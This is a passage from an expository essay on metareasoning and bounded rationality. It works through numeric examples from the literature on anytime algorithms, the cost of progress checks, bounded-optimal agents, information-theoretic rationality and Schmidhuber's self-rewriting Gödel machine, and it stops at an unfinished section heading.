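When Christopher Lin and colleagues extended the forecast to several cycles of thinking, its errors built up and the results became poor. More metareasoning can therefore make decisions worse, even if we ignore the computation it uses.

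Sezener argues that, for an agent that already reasons well, perfect metareasoning is likely to be worse than none, because both lead to the same solution and perfect metareasoning takes more computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either. Sezener compares this with three ways of adjusting a neural network. Random changes take almost no computation to choose but achieve little. Newton's method chooses each change very well but needs a lot of computation to do it. Stochastic gradient descent often gets the best results because its changes, though slightly inaccurate, take so little computation that it can make many more of them in the same time.

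Giving the controller fewer methods to choose from also limits its work. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) found that the best number of methods depends on how much the agent's environment varies and on the cost of metareasoning. Where two methods were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other was slow but accurate.

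### Dividing the time between planning and doing

The controllers so far decide whether to continue a computation. A controller can also make the computation itself faster, for example by looking for a better way to set up the problem. Spending time on this leaves less for the computation, so the agent has to divide its time between the two. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, write the total time as

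t = t_e + t_m + t_mm,

where t_e is the time spent executing the computation, t_m is the time spent planning it, and t_mm is the time spent working out how to divide the rest.

Suppose an agent can't speed up its computation and only has to decide when to stop. The value of its answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Working out when to stop takes t_mm = 0.01 seconds, and each second the agent spends reduces the net value by 0.04. The agent should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If each second instead reduces the net value by 0.08, it should compute for only 2.23 seconds, for a net value of 0.02. Including t_mm hardly affects either result.

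Now let planning increase the speed of the computation, as Horvitz and Breese do next. In place of the fixed rate of 0.1, suppose the rate is k + l × t_m, where k is 0.1 and l is 0.05, so each second of planning adds 0.05. If the agent has exactly ten seconds to divide and no other cost of delay, the model gives these results:

| Seconds planning | Seconds computing | Rate | Value of the answer |
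|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

If the agent has T seconds to divide, its best planning time is (T − k/l)/2, which is four seconds here. If T is less than k/l, which is two seconds here, the agent should not plan.

The time spent choosing the division comes out of the same ten seconds. If choosing takes one second, nine remain, and the best answer is worth 0.78. If it takes a little over three seconds, the best answer is worth no more than the 0.63 the agent could have had by computing immediately. Horvitz and Breese chose a model simple enough to solve with a formula, which takes far less time than this. That meets the condition for ending the regress, so they can treat t_mm as a small constant and add no further level of metareasoning.

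The same model applies to an agent that needs an answer of a certain quality as soon as possible. To reach 0.9 without planning, it would have to compute for 23 seconds. The best division is 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 of computing, about half the time in total. (These figures follow from the condition that Horvitz and Breese derive for the minimum; the final formula they print does not match it.)

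An agent must know k and l to use these formulas, and t_mm does not include the work of measuring them. In *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013, first published in 1990), Breese and Horvitz collected such measurements for a real program. A belief network is a diagram of how uncertain facts, such as diseases and symptoms, depend on one another. A program can calculate probabilities from it much faster after regrouping the facts into suitable clusters, but finding the best clusters is NP-hard.

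Breese and Horvitz generated random networks and recorded how quickly the search for clusters made progress and how long the calculations then took. Their controller used these records to estimate whether another half-second of searching would be worthwhile. They compared it with a fixed rule that accepted the first set of clusters the search produced.

The controller often did better than the fixed rule, depending on how an answer's value fell with delay. It gained most under some value functions where delay sharply reduced that value, because even an unlikely improvement in the clusters could save a lot. When value fell slowly, the controller stopped after its first half-second and did marginally worse than the fixed rule. The first set of clusters was usually so good that it left little room for improvement.

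With a strict deadline, the best planning time is the one that makes the computation most likely to finish in the time left. Here the controller and the fixed rule did equally well, because meeting the deadline depended more on the network than on how long the program searched. Breese and Horvitz caution that if each check on whether to continue takes a lot of computation, the overhead of metareasoning may outweigh its benefits.

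## Anytime algorithms and the price of checking progress

Breese and Horvitz's controller could stop the search for clusters after any half-second because the search kept a usable set ready. Dean and Boddy named such programs "anytime algorithms" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). An anytime algorithm returns some answer whenever it stops, gives better answers the longer it runs, and loses almost nothing if it pauses and resumes. Horvitz had described essentially the same idea in 1987 as "flexible computation".

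Dean and Boddy's example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot can't see an object until it passes the partition, and must classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The time available depends on the belt's speed and the number of other objects on it. A program that always takes three seconds can't finish if the robot has only two, and doesn't use the extra time if the robot has ten.

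### Performance profiles

To divide its time well, the robot needs a forecast of what more analysis would achieve. A performance profile provides one by giving the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each running time. The figures here are illustrative:

| Seconds of analysis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct classification | 50% | 70% | 82% | 90% | 94% | 96% |

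When each second adds less than the one before in every profile, Dean and Boddy can divide the robot's time simply, by working backwards from the last deadline. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in two seconds and object B in five. The last three seconds can only go to B, which brings its chance of being classified correctly to 90%. The first two seconds would add 20 and 12 points for A but only 4 and 2 for B, so both go to A, bringing its chance to 82%. The robot then classifies 1.72 objects correctly on average.

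If the robot worked forwards instead, it would give A the first second and B the next, because a first second on B appears to add 20 points. B would also get the last three seconds. A would finish at 70% and B at 94%, for an average of 1.64.

Dean and Boddy do not count the time this scheduling takes. They argue that it is negligible if the method is simple and the robot has only a few events to deal with.

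### Algorithms that need to know the deadline

The robot's program is interruptible, meaning that, unlike a contract algorithm, it does not have to be given its stopping time in advance. As an example of a contract algorithm, Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, describe a search whose depth is set to fit the deadline. If the deadline arrives early, the search may have no result to return.

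A program made of several anytime algorithms often becomes a contract algorithm. Greenwald and Zilberstein describe a hospital program that first diagnoses a patient and then plans the treatment. Suppose the diagnosis is right with probability 0.2 plus 0.1 for each minute spent on it, and the treatment plan then works with probability 0.4 plus 0.1 per minute. With four minutes in total, the best division is three for diagnosis and one for treatment. With six minutes, it is four and two. If the program has moved on to treatment after three minutes and the total is then extended from four minutes to six, it would have to go back to the diagnosis to follow the best schedule.

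Any contract algorithm can become interruptible through repeated runs, each with twice the time limit of the last: one second, then two, four, eight and so on. At the deadline, the program returns the answer from the last run it finished. The worst moment for a deadline is just before a run ends. If this is run number n, the program has used almost

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 seconds,

and the last run it finished took 2ⁿ⁻² seconds. The ratio of the two is 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻², which is always less than 4. Just before the fourth run ends, for example, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the best answer comes from a four-second run. The program therefore never needs more than four times as long as a contract algorithm that knew the deadline, provided that at least the first run has finished.

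Doubling is the best multiplier. If each run is r times as long as the last, the worst ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which reaches its minimum of 4 at r = 2 and is 4.5 at both r = 1.5 and r = 3. Greenwald and Zilberstein cite a 1999 proof that no other schedule of runs has a better worst case on one processor. With two processors, the lowest possible worst-case ratio is about 2.6.

The factor applies to time, and how much quality is lost depends on the profile. If the figures in the robot's table were for a contract algorithm and the deadline came after five seconds, the last finished run would be the two-second one, and the robot would have an 82% chance of being right instead of 96%.

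This construction requires no forecasts or decisions, so controlling the program takes almost no computation, but the program may waste up to three-quarters of its time. Greenwald and Zilberstein point out that some of the waste comes from starting each run from scratch, and that a program with probabilities for the deadline could choose better run lengths. That would require a forecast again. The construction also has no test for whether an answer is good enough, so something else has to stop the program.

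### What a check costs

An agent can set its stopping time at the start or check its progress along the way and decide then. In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) recommend setting the time at the start when both the algorithm's progress and the loss from delay are predictable. If progress varies from run to run, checking lets the agent stop early when a run goes well and continue longer when it doesn't.

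Checking progress may itself take a lot of work. Consider a program that looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It can easily add up the length of its current route, but not how much shorter the route could be. In Hansen and Zilberstein's example, the shortest route might be 100 in one problem and 250 in another. A route of 250 would be two and a half times the shortest length in the first problem but optimal in the second. To be certain which case it is in, the program would need to know the length of the shortest route, which it is still trying to find. It can calculate a limit on how much longer its route is than the shortest one, but that takes further computation.

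Checks take even more computation in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good way to train a model on a given set of data. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) notes that judging one candidate method involves using it to train a model and then testing that model.

Hansen and Zilberstein therefore charge a fixed price, C, for each check. Their states consist of the quality of the current answer, q, and the time used so far, t. In each state, the policy chooses how much longer to run, Δt, and whether to check at the end of that time or act without checking. The value of a state is the higher of two quantities, each calculated with the best choice of Δt:

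- the average of U(q′, t + Δt), if the agent will act without checking;
- the average of V(q′, t + Δt) − C, if it will check.

Here q′ is the quality after the extra time, U is the utility of acting at that point, and V is the value of being in the new state and choosing well from then on. The averages use a profile that gives the probability of each later quality, given the present one. Dynamic programming calculates V for the latest time first and works backwards. Since V takes later choices into account, the policy doesn't stop too early, as the myopic policy can. This policy is optimal if the present quality contains all the information relevant to future progress.

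### A three-step example

Suppose a program can take up to three steps to improve a delivery route before the van leaves. If it hasn't yet found a near-perfect route, each step has an even chance of finding one. A near-perfect route is worth 40 more than the starting route and can't be improved further. Each step subtracts 4 from the net value. The program always keeps the shortest route it has found, but to learn whether that route is near-perfect it must run a check, which subtracts another 3. It stops as soon as a check shows that the route is near-perfect.

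| What the program does | Average worth of the route | Cost of search | Cost of checks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs two steps without checking | 30 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| Runs three steps without checking | 35 | 12 | 0 | 23 |
| Checks after every step | 35 | 7 | 5.25 | 22.75 |
| Checks after the first and second steps | 35 | 7 | 4.5 | 23.5 |
| Checks only after the first step | 35 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
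| Checks only after the second step | 35 | 9 | 3 | 23 |

The program searches least when it checks after every step, but it does worse than if it never checked. The check after the third step comes too late to affect anything, and even without it the program does worse than if it checked once.

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backward from the last step. If a check after the second step brings bad news, the last step is worth 0.5 × 40 − 4 = 16. If a check after the first step brings bad news, the program has two sensible options. It can run both remaining steps without checking, which is worth 30 − 8 = 22, or run one step and check again, which is worth 20 − 4 − 3 + 0.5 × 16 = 21, so the second check is not worthwhile. At the start, running one step and checking is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 22 − 4 − 3 = 24, compared with 23 for running all three steps without checking.

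The best number of checks depends on the cost of each one. If a check costs less than 2, the program should check after each of the first two steps. If it costs between 2 and 4, the program should check only after the first step, and if it costs more than 4, the program should never check. Hansen's *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (1994) makes a similar point about agents that incur a cost when they observe the world. The lowest-cost strategy probably lies between observing after every action and never observing.

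Greenwald and Zilberstein give a policy of this kind for a program that improves a tour of cities. The program runs for five time steps and then checks how good the tour is on a scale from 0 to 5. At 5 it stops. At 3 or 4 it runs for one more step before checking again, at 2 for three steps, and at 1 for four. At 0 it runs for six more steps and then acts without another check. Frequent checks are useful when the tour is good because the program may be close to the point where it should stop. If the tour is very poor, the program will need the remaining time regardless of the result of a check.

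As in the sampling example, most of the computation for control goes into calculating the table in advance, which the price C does not include. When checks are free, this work grows in proportion to the number of time steps times the square of the number of quality levels. With 100 time steps and 10 levels, it takes on the order of 10,000 operations. Choosing the intervals between checks can multiply the work by up to the number of time steps.

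### Planning while options expire

In the delivery example, the van leaves at the same time whichever route the program is considering, but often each plan has its own deadline. For example, a traveller who is still comparing a bus with a train may miss the bus.

In *Beyond Cost-to-go Estimates in Situated Temporal Planning*, Coles, Shperberg and colleagues consider a planner that has many partial plans and can work on only one at a time. The planner may be uncertain how long each plan will take to complete and when it will expire. It tries to maximise the chance of completing at least one plan in time. This problem is NP-hard, but a planner can solve it in polynomial time if the deadlines are known and the returns to planning diminish in a particular way.

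An earlier approximate rule had worked well in simulations, but it needed complete probability distributions for every partial plan. It was also too slow for a real planner, because the number of partial plans typically grows exponentially and the planner must choose among them at every step. Coles and colleagues replaced it with a score that needs only two estimates, the time until the plan expires, D, and the planning time it still needs, e:

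score = (D − e)/e + α/D.

The first term counts as zero if D is less than e. The second gives extra weight to urgent plans, by an amount that depends on α. The planner puts a lower limit on D in the second term to keep that term bounded.

Suppose α is zero. The traveller's bus plan needs 4 more minutes of work and expires in 10 minutes, so it scores 1.5. The train plan needs 20 minutes and expires in 30, so it scores 0.5. A taxi plan that needs 6 minutes and expires in 5 scores zero. The traveller should work on the bus plan first. If it fails after 4 minutes, 26 minutes remain for the train plan, which is enough. If the traveller started with the train plan, the bus plan would expire before that work was done.

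Coles and colleagues tested the rule on 42 problems from a robot logistics competition, in which robots carry workpieces between machines and deliver orders within set times. A planner using the standard method, which favours partial plans that seem closest to the goal, solved 21. With the new rule it solved 27 to 30, depending on α. It solved 29 with α at zero and 27 even with a large negative α, which favours distant deadlines. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing the time left with the work left. The planner's running time counted towards the deadlines, so these results take into account the time spent applying the rule.

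Some agents can plan their next move while they carry out the present one. This planning takes no extra time, but an agent may still gain by pausing to think for longer. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml have the agent pause only if the time it expects to save in reaching its goal is greater than the length of the pause. On a grid with nested dead ends, an agent that planned its entire route first reached the goal in 166 units of time. One that never paused after its first search took 5,322, and adding the pausing rule reduced this to 970. On another grid, the agent that planned its entire route first took 29,578 units, while the agent with the pausing rule took 2,997 and didn't pause after its first search.

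The rule adapted to both grids, although it was far from the best method on the first. These totals measure planning time by how many positions the search examined. They leave out the calculation behind each decision to pause, which integrates numerically over the possible costs of the two best moves.

### Stopping without checking

When a planner accounts for chance, its plan can be especially hard to evaluate because it must cover many possible outcomes. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) trained a controller to decide, without evaluating the plan, when such a planner should stop.

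One of the two test worlds is a sea full of treasure. The agent starts at the surface, its attempts to change speed sometimes fail, and deeper treasure tends to be more valuable. More planning may slightly improve the path to one treasure or suddenly reveal a better one, so returns do not diminish steadily. The controller can let the planner run for up to 20 steps, with a penalty per step that varies from problem to problem. Before each step, it also chooses one of four planner settings, some of which produce a rough plan quickly while others take longer to produce a better one.

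The controller relies on easily read signs such as how the search has developed, the size of the sea, the chance that an action fails and the cost of planning. It learned what these signs imply about the plan through 600,000 steps of trial and error. Whenever it chose to act during training, the researchers simulated the plan many times to estimate the plan's true cost. The finished controller no longer needed this evaluation.

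Budd and colleagues compared this controller with two others that estimated the plan's quality at every step. One took the midpoint between the planner's upper and lower limits on the plan's cost. This required almost no computation, but the limits were so far apart at first that the controller tended to stop too early. The other evaluated the plan accurately, which increased the computation spent on deliberation by 50% to 100%. It learned to stop very early on every problem, because the better estimates did not make up for the extra computation.

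On 1,000 new problems, the main controller, which did not evaluate plans, had a significantly lower average cost than either alternative, counting both planning and acting. It also stopped sooner when the cost of planning was high and chose faster settings. A version without information about that cost did worse. The main controller also beat both alternatives in the other test world, a car race, but the signs from the search barely helped there.

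The accurate controller had to evaluate the plan at every step, and Budd and colleagues did not test one that could choose when to evaluate. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against constant checking than against checking in general. In the delivery example, a single check is still worthwhile even though it takes three-quarters as long as a step of search, a ratio within the range they measured. They also measured time by the number of states the planner visited, which leaves out the work of consulting the trained controller, though they consider that work minimal.

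### Who pays for the profile

Somebody has to gather the information behind these policies. *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) describes how the designers of the Phoenix planner hand-wrote its rules for predicting missed deadlines and adjusted them by trial and error. The usual way to build a performance profile is to run the algorithm on sample problems and record the quality of its answer at regular intervals. To build one for 12-city tours, Hansen and Zilberstein solved 1,000 random problems.

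In the delivery example, running all three steps and checking after each would cost 21 per sample problem, or 21,000 for 1,000 problems. The best policy gains only 1 per delivery over always running three steps without checking, so at these rates it would take 21,000 deliveries to recover the cost of the profile. The real number of deliveries could be much lower, since computing time usually costs less overnight than while a van waits.

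A profile is also less accurate when later problems differ from the sample used to measure it. Greenwald and Zilberstein note that profiles are sensitive to the size of a problem and the type of input. In 2003 they complained that profiles took too much simulation and that no theory explained how to generalise from some problems to others. A designer can measure a separate profile for each class of problem, but this requires more samples and a way to classify new problems. Budd and colleagues' controller partly avoids the need for separate profiles by using facts about each problem. But its test problems came from the same random generator as its training problems, so the test doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of sea.

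Suppose the delivery program meets a harder set of routes, on which each step has a one in ten chance of success instead of an even one. It should not search at all, since a step now brings in only 4 on average and costs 4. If it follows the old policy, it runs one step and a check, which usually shows that the step failed. Because the program still uses the old profile, it attributes the failure to chance and runs the other two steps. Its average result is a loss of 3.36, compared with the gain of 24 predicted from the profile. The check measures the route correctly but does not show that the profile is wrong. The program could discover the error by recording its results over many deliveries, but this would be another form of monitoring with its own cost.

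*Monitoring With Limited Information* offers a method for cases with too little data for a reliable profile. The decision maker can observe a changing system only a limited number of times and must choose when to observe it and when to stop. The method uses a range of possible developments, updated after each observation, instead of estimating a probability for each one. This reduces the data and computation it needs, but the decision maker still has to choose a range wide enough to include what happens.

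## Judging the whole program, controller included

Every method so far counts some of the agent's computation and leaves some out, such as consulting the controller, filling in its table or measuring a performance profile. A designer who only has to choose between two agents can avoid this bookkeeping by running both and comparing the results. An agent that spends too long on control acts late, which worsens its results whether or not anyone has counted that time.

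In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned this comparison into a definition. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if it is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

V(l, M, E) is the average utility of what happens in the world when M runs the program l, and "argmax" selects the program with the highest average. The formula has no term that penalizes thinking. A second spent choosing a calculation delays the agent's action as much as a second spent carrying it out, so the definition counts every second once, at whatever level it is spent.

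A best program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a computer with 8 megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of memory. It can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and at least one of them scores best on average under tournament rules. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it won't be the best because it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

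### Why another level does not help

Good's Type II rationality, as Russell and Subramanian interpret it, instead requires the agent to find the best sequence of computations for each decision, together with the action it leads to. Finding that sequence may take longer than the decision allows. Good's own proposal for controlling a chess program was simple and nearly practical, but the computations it selected were far from the best. Each of those choices is a mistake when judged one move at a time, and makes sense only as part of a design that saves time on every move.

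An agent has to trade the quality of its metareasoning against its speed. Russell has argued that adding a meta-metalevel to manage this trade-off would not solve the problem, because the same trade-off would arise in that level's own reasoning. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs, however many levels each contains.

The drawback is that the definition can't be used to judge single acts. Thorstad would still ask whether the doctor's choice of treatment was rational. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) argues that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a limited agent, because it means asking what to do when working that out is impossible. He holds that one can only ask how to configure the agent so that it does best on average. Russell and Subramanian compare the change to the move in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general rules.

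Choosing programs instead of actions can also change what counts as a good strategy. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, unlimited reasoners defect in all of them. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states, which restricts their memory rather than their time. These players have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, provided the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

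### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The program is a list of neural networks, which the machine runs in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. If none has, the letter goes to a reject bin.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes one second and reads 60% of letters correctly, a slow one takes four seconds and reads 90%, and a rejected letter counts as zero. (These figures are illustrative.)

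| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Runs the fast network only | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |
| Runs the slow network only | 0.6 × 90% = 54% |
| Runs the fast network, then the slow one | 0.4 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 69% |
| Takes 0.1 seconds to find out when the next letter is due, then runs the slow network if it can finish and the fast one if not | 0.3 × 60% + 0.59 × 90% = 71.1% |
| Does the same, but takes a full second to find out | 0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 63% |

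The last two programs contain a controller, which improves results only if it takes less than a third of a second. We can discover this without setting a separate penalty for control, because a slower controller makes the slow network finish later, and fewer letters reach the right bin.

Russell and Subramanian's own programs use a fixed list of networks instead of such a controller. If the deadline is known in advance, the best list contains only the most accurate network that finishes in time. If each second of running time carries a fixed penalty, the best list contains only the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting its total penalty. A longer list becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain.

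They simulated a sorter with 40 networks to choose from, with running times of 1 to 40 seconds. When a letter arrived every ten seconds on average, the best list scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The score combined accuracy, speed and the rate of rejected letters. In a further test, they fixed the average gap between letters at 20 seconds and changed only how much the gaps varied. As the gaps became more variable, the best list performed just as well, and its lead over the best single network grew.

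### Who looks for the best program

Finding that list also takes computation. The best list runs its networks in order of accuracy, but that still leaves 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best one by dynamic programming, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the number of networks times their total running time. For 40 networks, that is about 1.3 million steps. The sorter doesn't perform these steps, and its score doesn't include them.

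An obvious objection to bounded optimality is that it moves the work of deliberation from the agent to the designer. The designer is limited too, and may wonder whether another week spent searching for a better program is worth the salary. One reply is that if a sorter handles letters for years, its design cost per letter may be negligible. This reply works only for agents that meet many similar problems.

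In Savage's bet, the agent faces just one problem. The best program for betting on a particular digit of π simply prints that digit, and it wins $10 without computing anything. But the designer has to know the digit already to pick this program from the ten that each print a different one. The standard theory required the bettor to be logically omniscient. Bounded optimality removes this requirement from the agent but, in this extreme case, imposes it on whoever selects the program.

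One can answer that a definition of the best program need not provide a way to find it. It still defines what makes one program better than another, and a designer can often test which of two programs is better by running both. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for anything much more complex than their sorter.

They also show that an approximate search can be good enough. Suppose a learning program trains the networks and estimates each one's accuracy. If every network is within 2 percentage points of the best possible for its running time, and every estimate is within 1 point of the truth, then the list built from them loses at most 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 points compared with the best list. Given enough examples, the learning program can meet these conditions with high probability.

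This learning takes place outside the sorter. If an agent learned while it worked, the learning would use the machine's time and would count under the definition. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such an agent may have no stable best design if its program is small, and may have to keep rewriting itself as its old design becomes obsolete.

Judging the whole program does not settle when the designer should stop looking for a better one. That is still a decision about how much to deliberate, and it raises the same difficulties.

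### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality also depends on small details of the hardware. A computer scientist comparing sorting algorithms usually ignores a factor of two in speed and asks how the running time grows with the size of the list. Russell and Subramanian relax their own definition in the same way. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

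V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n above n₀.

Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is the program's result in the worst environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. They call a program that meets the definition "basically along the right lines" because it needs only a faster machine to match any other program. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program k times as long because the programs control how long they run.

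With this allowance, one program can serve every deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, much like the repeated runs that make a contract algorithm interruptible. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, running the first procedure and then the second is an optimal program, with an average quality of 0.25.

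The universal program runs the first procedure twice and then the third. On the original machine it finishes the third after 11 seconds, which is too late, so it averages only 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On this faster machine it is never behind the optimal program running on the original machine, and it averages 0.55.

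The universal program can't always determine when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it can stop then. If each second of computation instead lowers the value of the result, the right stopping time depends on the rate of loss, and the designer has to supply a target quality. Russell and Subramanian set the target at the quality the best program for that rate would reach, so the designer must already know how well that program does.

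Allowing a constant factor also lets a program pass while spending much of its time on control. A program that spends three-quarters of its time on control, and otherwise does what the best program does, passes with k = 4. In the earlier sampling example, the best controller did worse than a fixed rule of nine samples when each control decision took as long as a sample. On a machine twice as fast, the controller would net about 0.610, compared with 0.605 for the fixed rule on the original machine. It would therefore pass this kind of test with k = 2, even though an agent with only the original machine would do better using the fixed rule.

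### Putting the limit into the objective

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and colleagues argue that metareasoning can't define limited rationality. If an agent subtracts the cost of evaluating a plan from the plan's utility, it gets another function to maximise, and maximising that function has a further cost. They conclude that an agent cannot fully grasp its own resources for deliberation, but they don't object to metareasoning as a practical technique.

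Their alternative is an agent that tries to maximise utility and is interrupted at a point it could not foresee. To an outside observer, its choices look like a compromise between utility and effort. Ortega and colleagues describe that compromise with a quantity called free energy:

F[P] = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

U(x) is the utility of option x, Q(x) is the probability that the agent would choose x before deliberating, and P(x) is the probability afterwards. The first sum is the average utility of the choice. The second measures, as information, how far deliberation has shifted the probabilities, and is zero if they haven't changed. The number α sets how much this shift counts against utility, and the higher α is, the less a given shift reduces F. The P that maximises F gives each option a probability proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

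An agent can choose with these probabilities without calculating any of them. It draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again.

Suppose one option in a hundred is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing, and the agent doesn't know which are which. With α = 0, it takes the first option it draws. With α = 2, it examines about 7 options on average and has a 7% chance of choosing a good one. With α = 5, it examines about 60 and has a 60% chance. These figures depend only on the proportion of good options, so they are the same for a hundred options or a million.

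This approach avoids the regress because the agent never considers whether to continue searching. But someone has to choose α. If examining an option takes a minute and the agent has ten minutes, α = 5 is a poor setting, and finding a better one means deciding how much to deliberate. The agent also needs to know U* in advance.

The information term is also a poor guide to time, because it is the same whether examining an option takes a second or an hour. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their measure relates to the usual measures of computing time and memory. Their formula makes limited information part of the objective, but an agent that has to limit its time or spending would still need a way to convert information into time or money.

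### Programs that forecast their own running time

The claim that an agent cannot fully grasp its own resources is too broad. A program that always runs for exactly 100 steps can contain a correct statement that it does, much as a restaurant bill can include a service charge on itself. The real limit concerns a general method for forecasting the running time of any program, and a short argument establishes it:

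1. Suppose a forecaster reads the text of any program and always returns the exact number of steps the program will take.
2. Write a program, D, that contains a copy of the forecaster and can reproduce its own text. (Programs that print their own text are a standard programming exercise.)
3. D runs the forecaster on D and gets a number, say 5,000.
4. D then counts through another 5,000 steps and stops.

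D has taken more than 5,000 steps, so the forecast was wrong, as any other number would be. If the forecaster predicts that D will never stop, D can stop immediately. This is a diagonal argument, similar to Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members.

The argument so far doesn't depend on how long the forecaster takes to run. Its running time matters when every program has to finish within some limit, such as a million steps. An exact forecaster then exists, because it can run the program and count the steps. But it may need the full million steps, which leaves D no time to use the forecast.

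Suppose a forecaster always answers within 1,000 steps. D can run it and have more than 990,000 steps left. If the forecast is below 900,000, D continues until it has passed that number and then stops. If the forecast is 900,000 or more, D stops at once. Either way, the forecast is wrong and D finishes within its limit. A forecaster that is exact for every program must therefore sometimes take nearly as many steps as the program it is forecasting.

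The argument still allows some correct forecasts. "At most a million steps" is correct for every program in this group and takes no work. A forecaster can also be exact for programs with a simple structure, such as one that always takes nine samples. The difficulty arises when a program's running time depends on the forecast, which can easily happen in a controller. If a controller forecasts that it will finish 40 seconds early and uses those seconds for more deliberation, it no longer finishes early. The controller could look for a forecast that stays true after being acted on, or leave a margin.

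An agent can stay within a budget by metering its computation, even if it can't predict how much it will use. For example, a cut-off after a million steps stops D as reliably as any other program.

A computer takes time even to read its own memory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that records facts about its memory, each stamped with the time. In one example, the computer starts to read four bits at step 7,770,000, and the record is stamped 7,775,555. It used those 5,555 steps to check that the bits would not change while it read them and to read the clock. Some parts of its memory, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change too quickly for it to read directly.

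### A machine that rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's computer is a Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, and the other searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own code. They also define the machine's utility, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

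The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its present code, which continues to search for other rewrites. So the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite that the search would find later.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 12 an hour, or 12,000 in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching, it would find a rewrite that earns 15 an hour after another 100 hours. Waiting is then worth 100 × 10 + 900 × 15 = 14,500, so the machine can't prove that it should switch, provided its axioms are sound. If the better rewrite were 900 hours away, waiting would be worth only 10,500, and switching would be right even though it ends the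 search.

Now suppose the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher intact and just as fast. Switching at once is worth 100 × 12 + 900 × 15 = 14,700, which is more than 14,500. The machine should therefore make the small improvement now and the larger one later.

The time t₁ appears in the theorem because checking a proof and switching programs also take time. When the machine has a proof, it tests whether it can still set the switch before t₁. If it can't, it does not switch. Otherwise it sets the switch, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the new code.

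A rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher. It can even change the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement as measured by the old one. A proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must therefore account for its effect on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one. The machine needs no separate controller to decide how long to search for proofs, because searching uses up part of its lifetime and both sides of the inequality account for that time.

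Schmidhuber calls the resulting rewrites globally optimal, in the sense that switching is better than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This does not guarantee that the machine will become the bounded-optimal program for its hardware, because the comparison excludes rewrites that the searcher would never find, and one of those might be far better.

### Why everything depends on finding proofs

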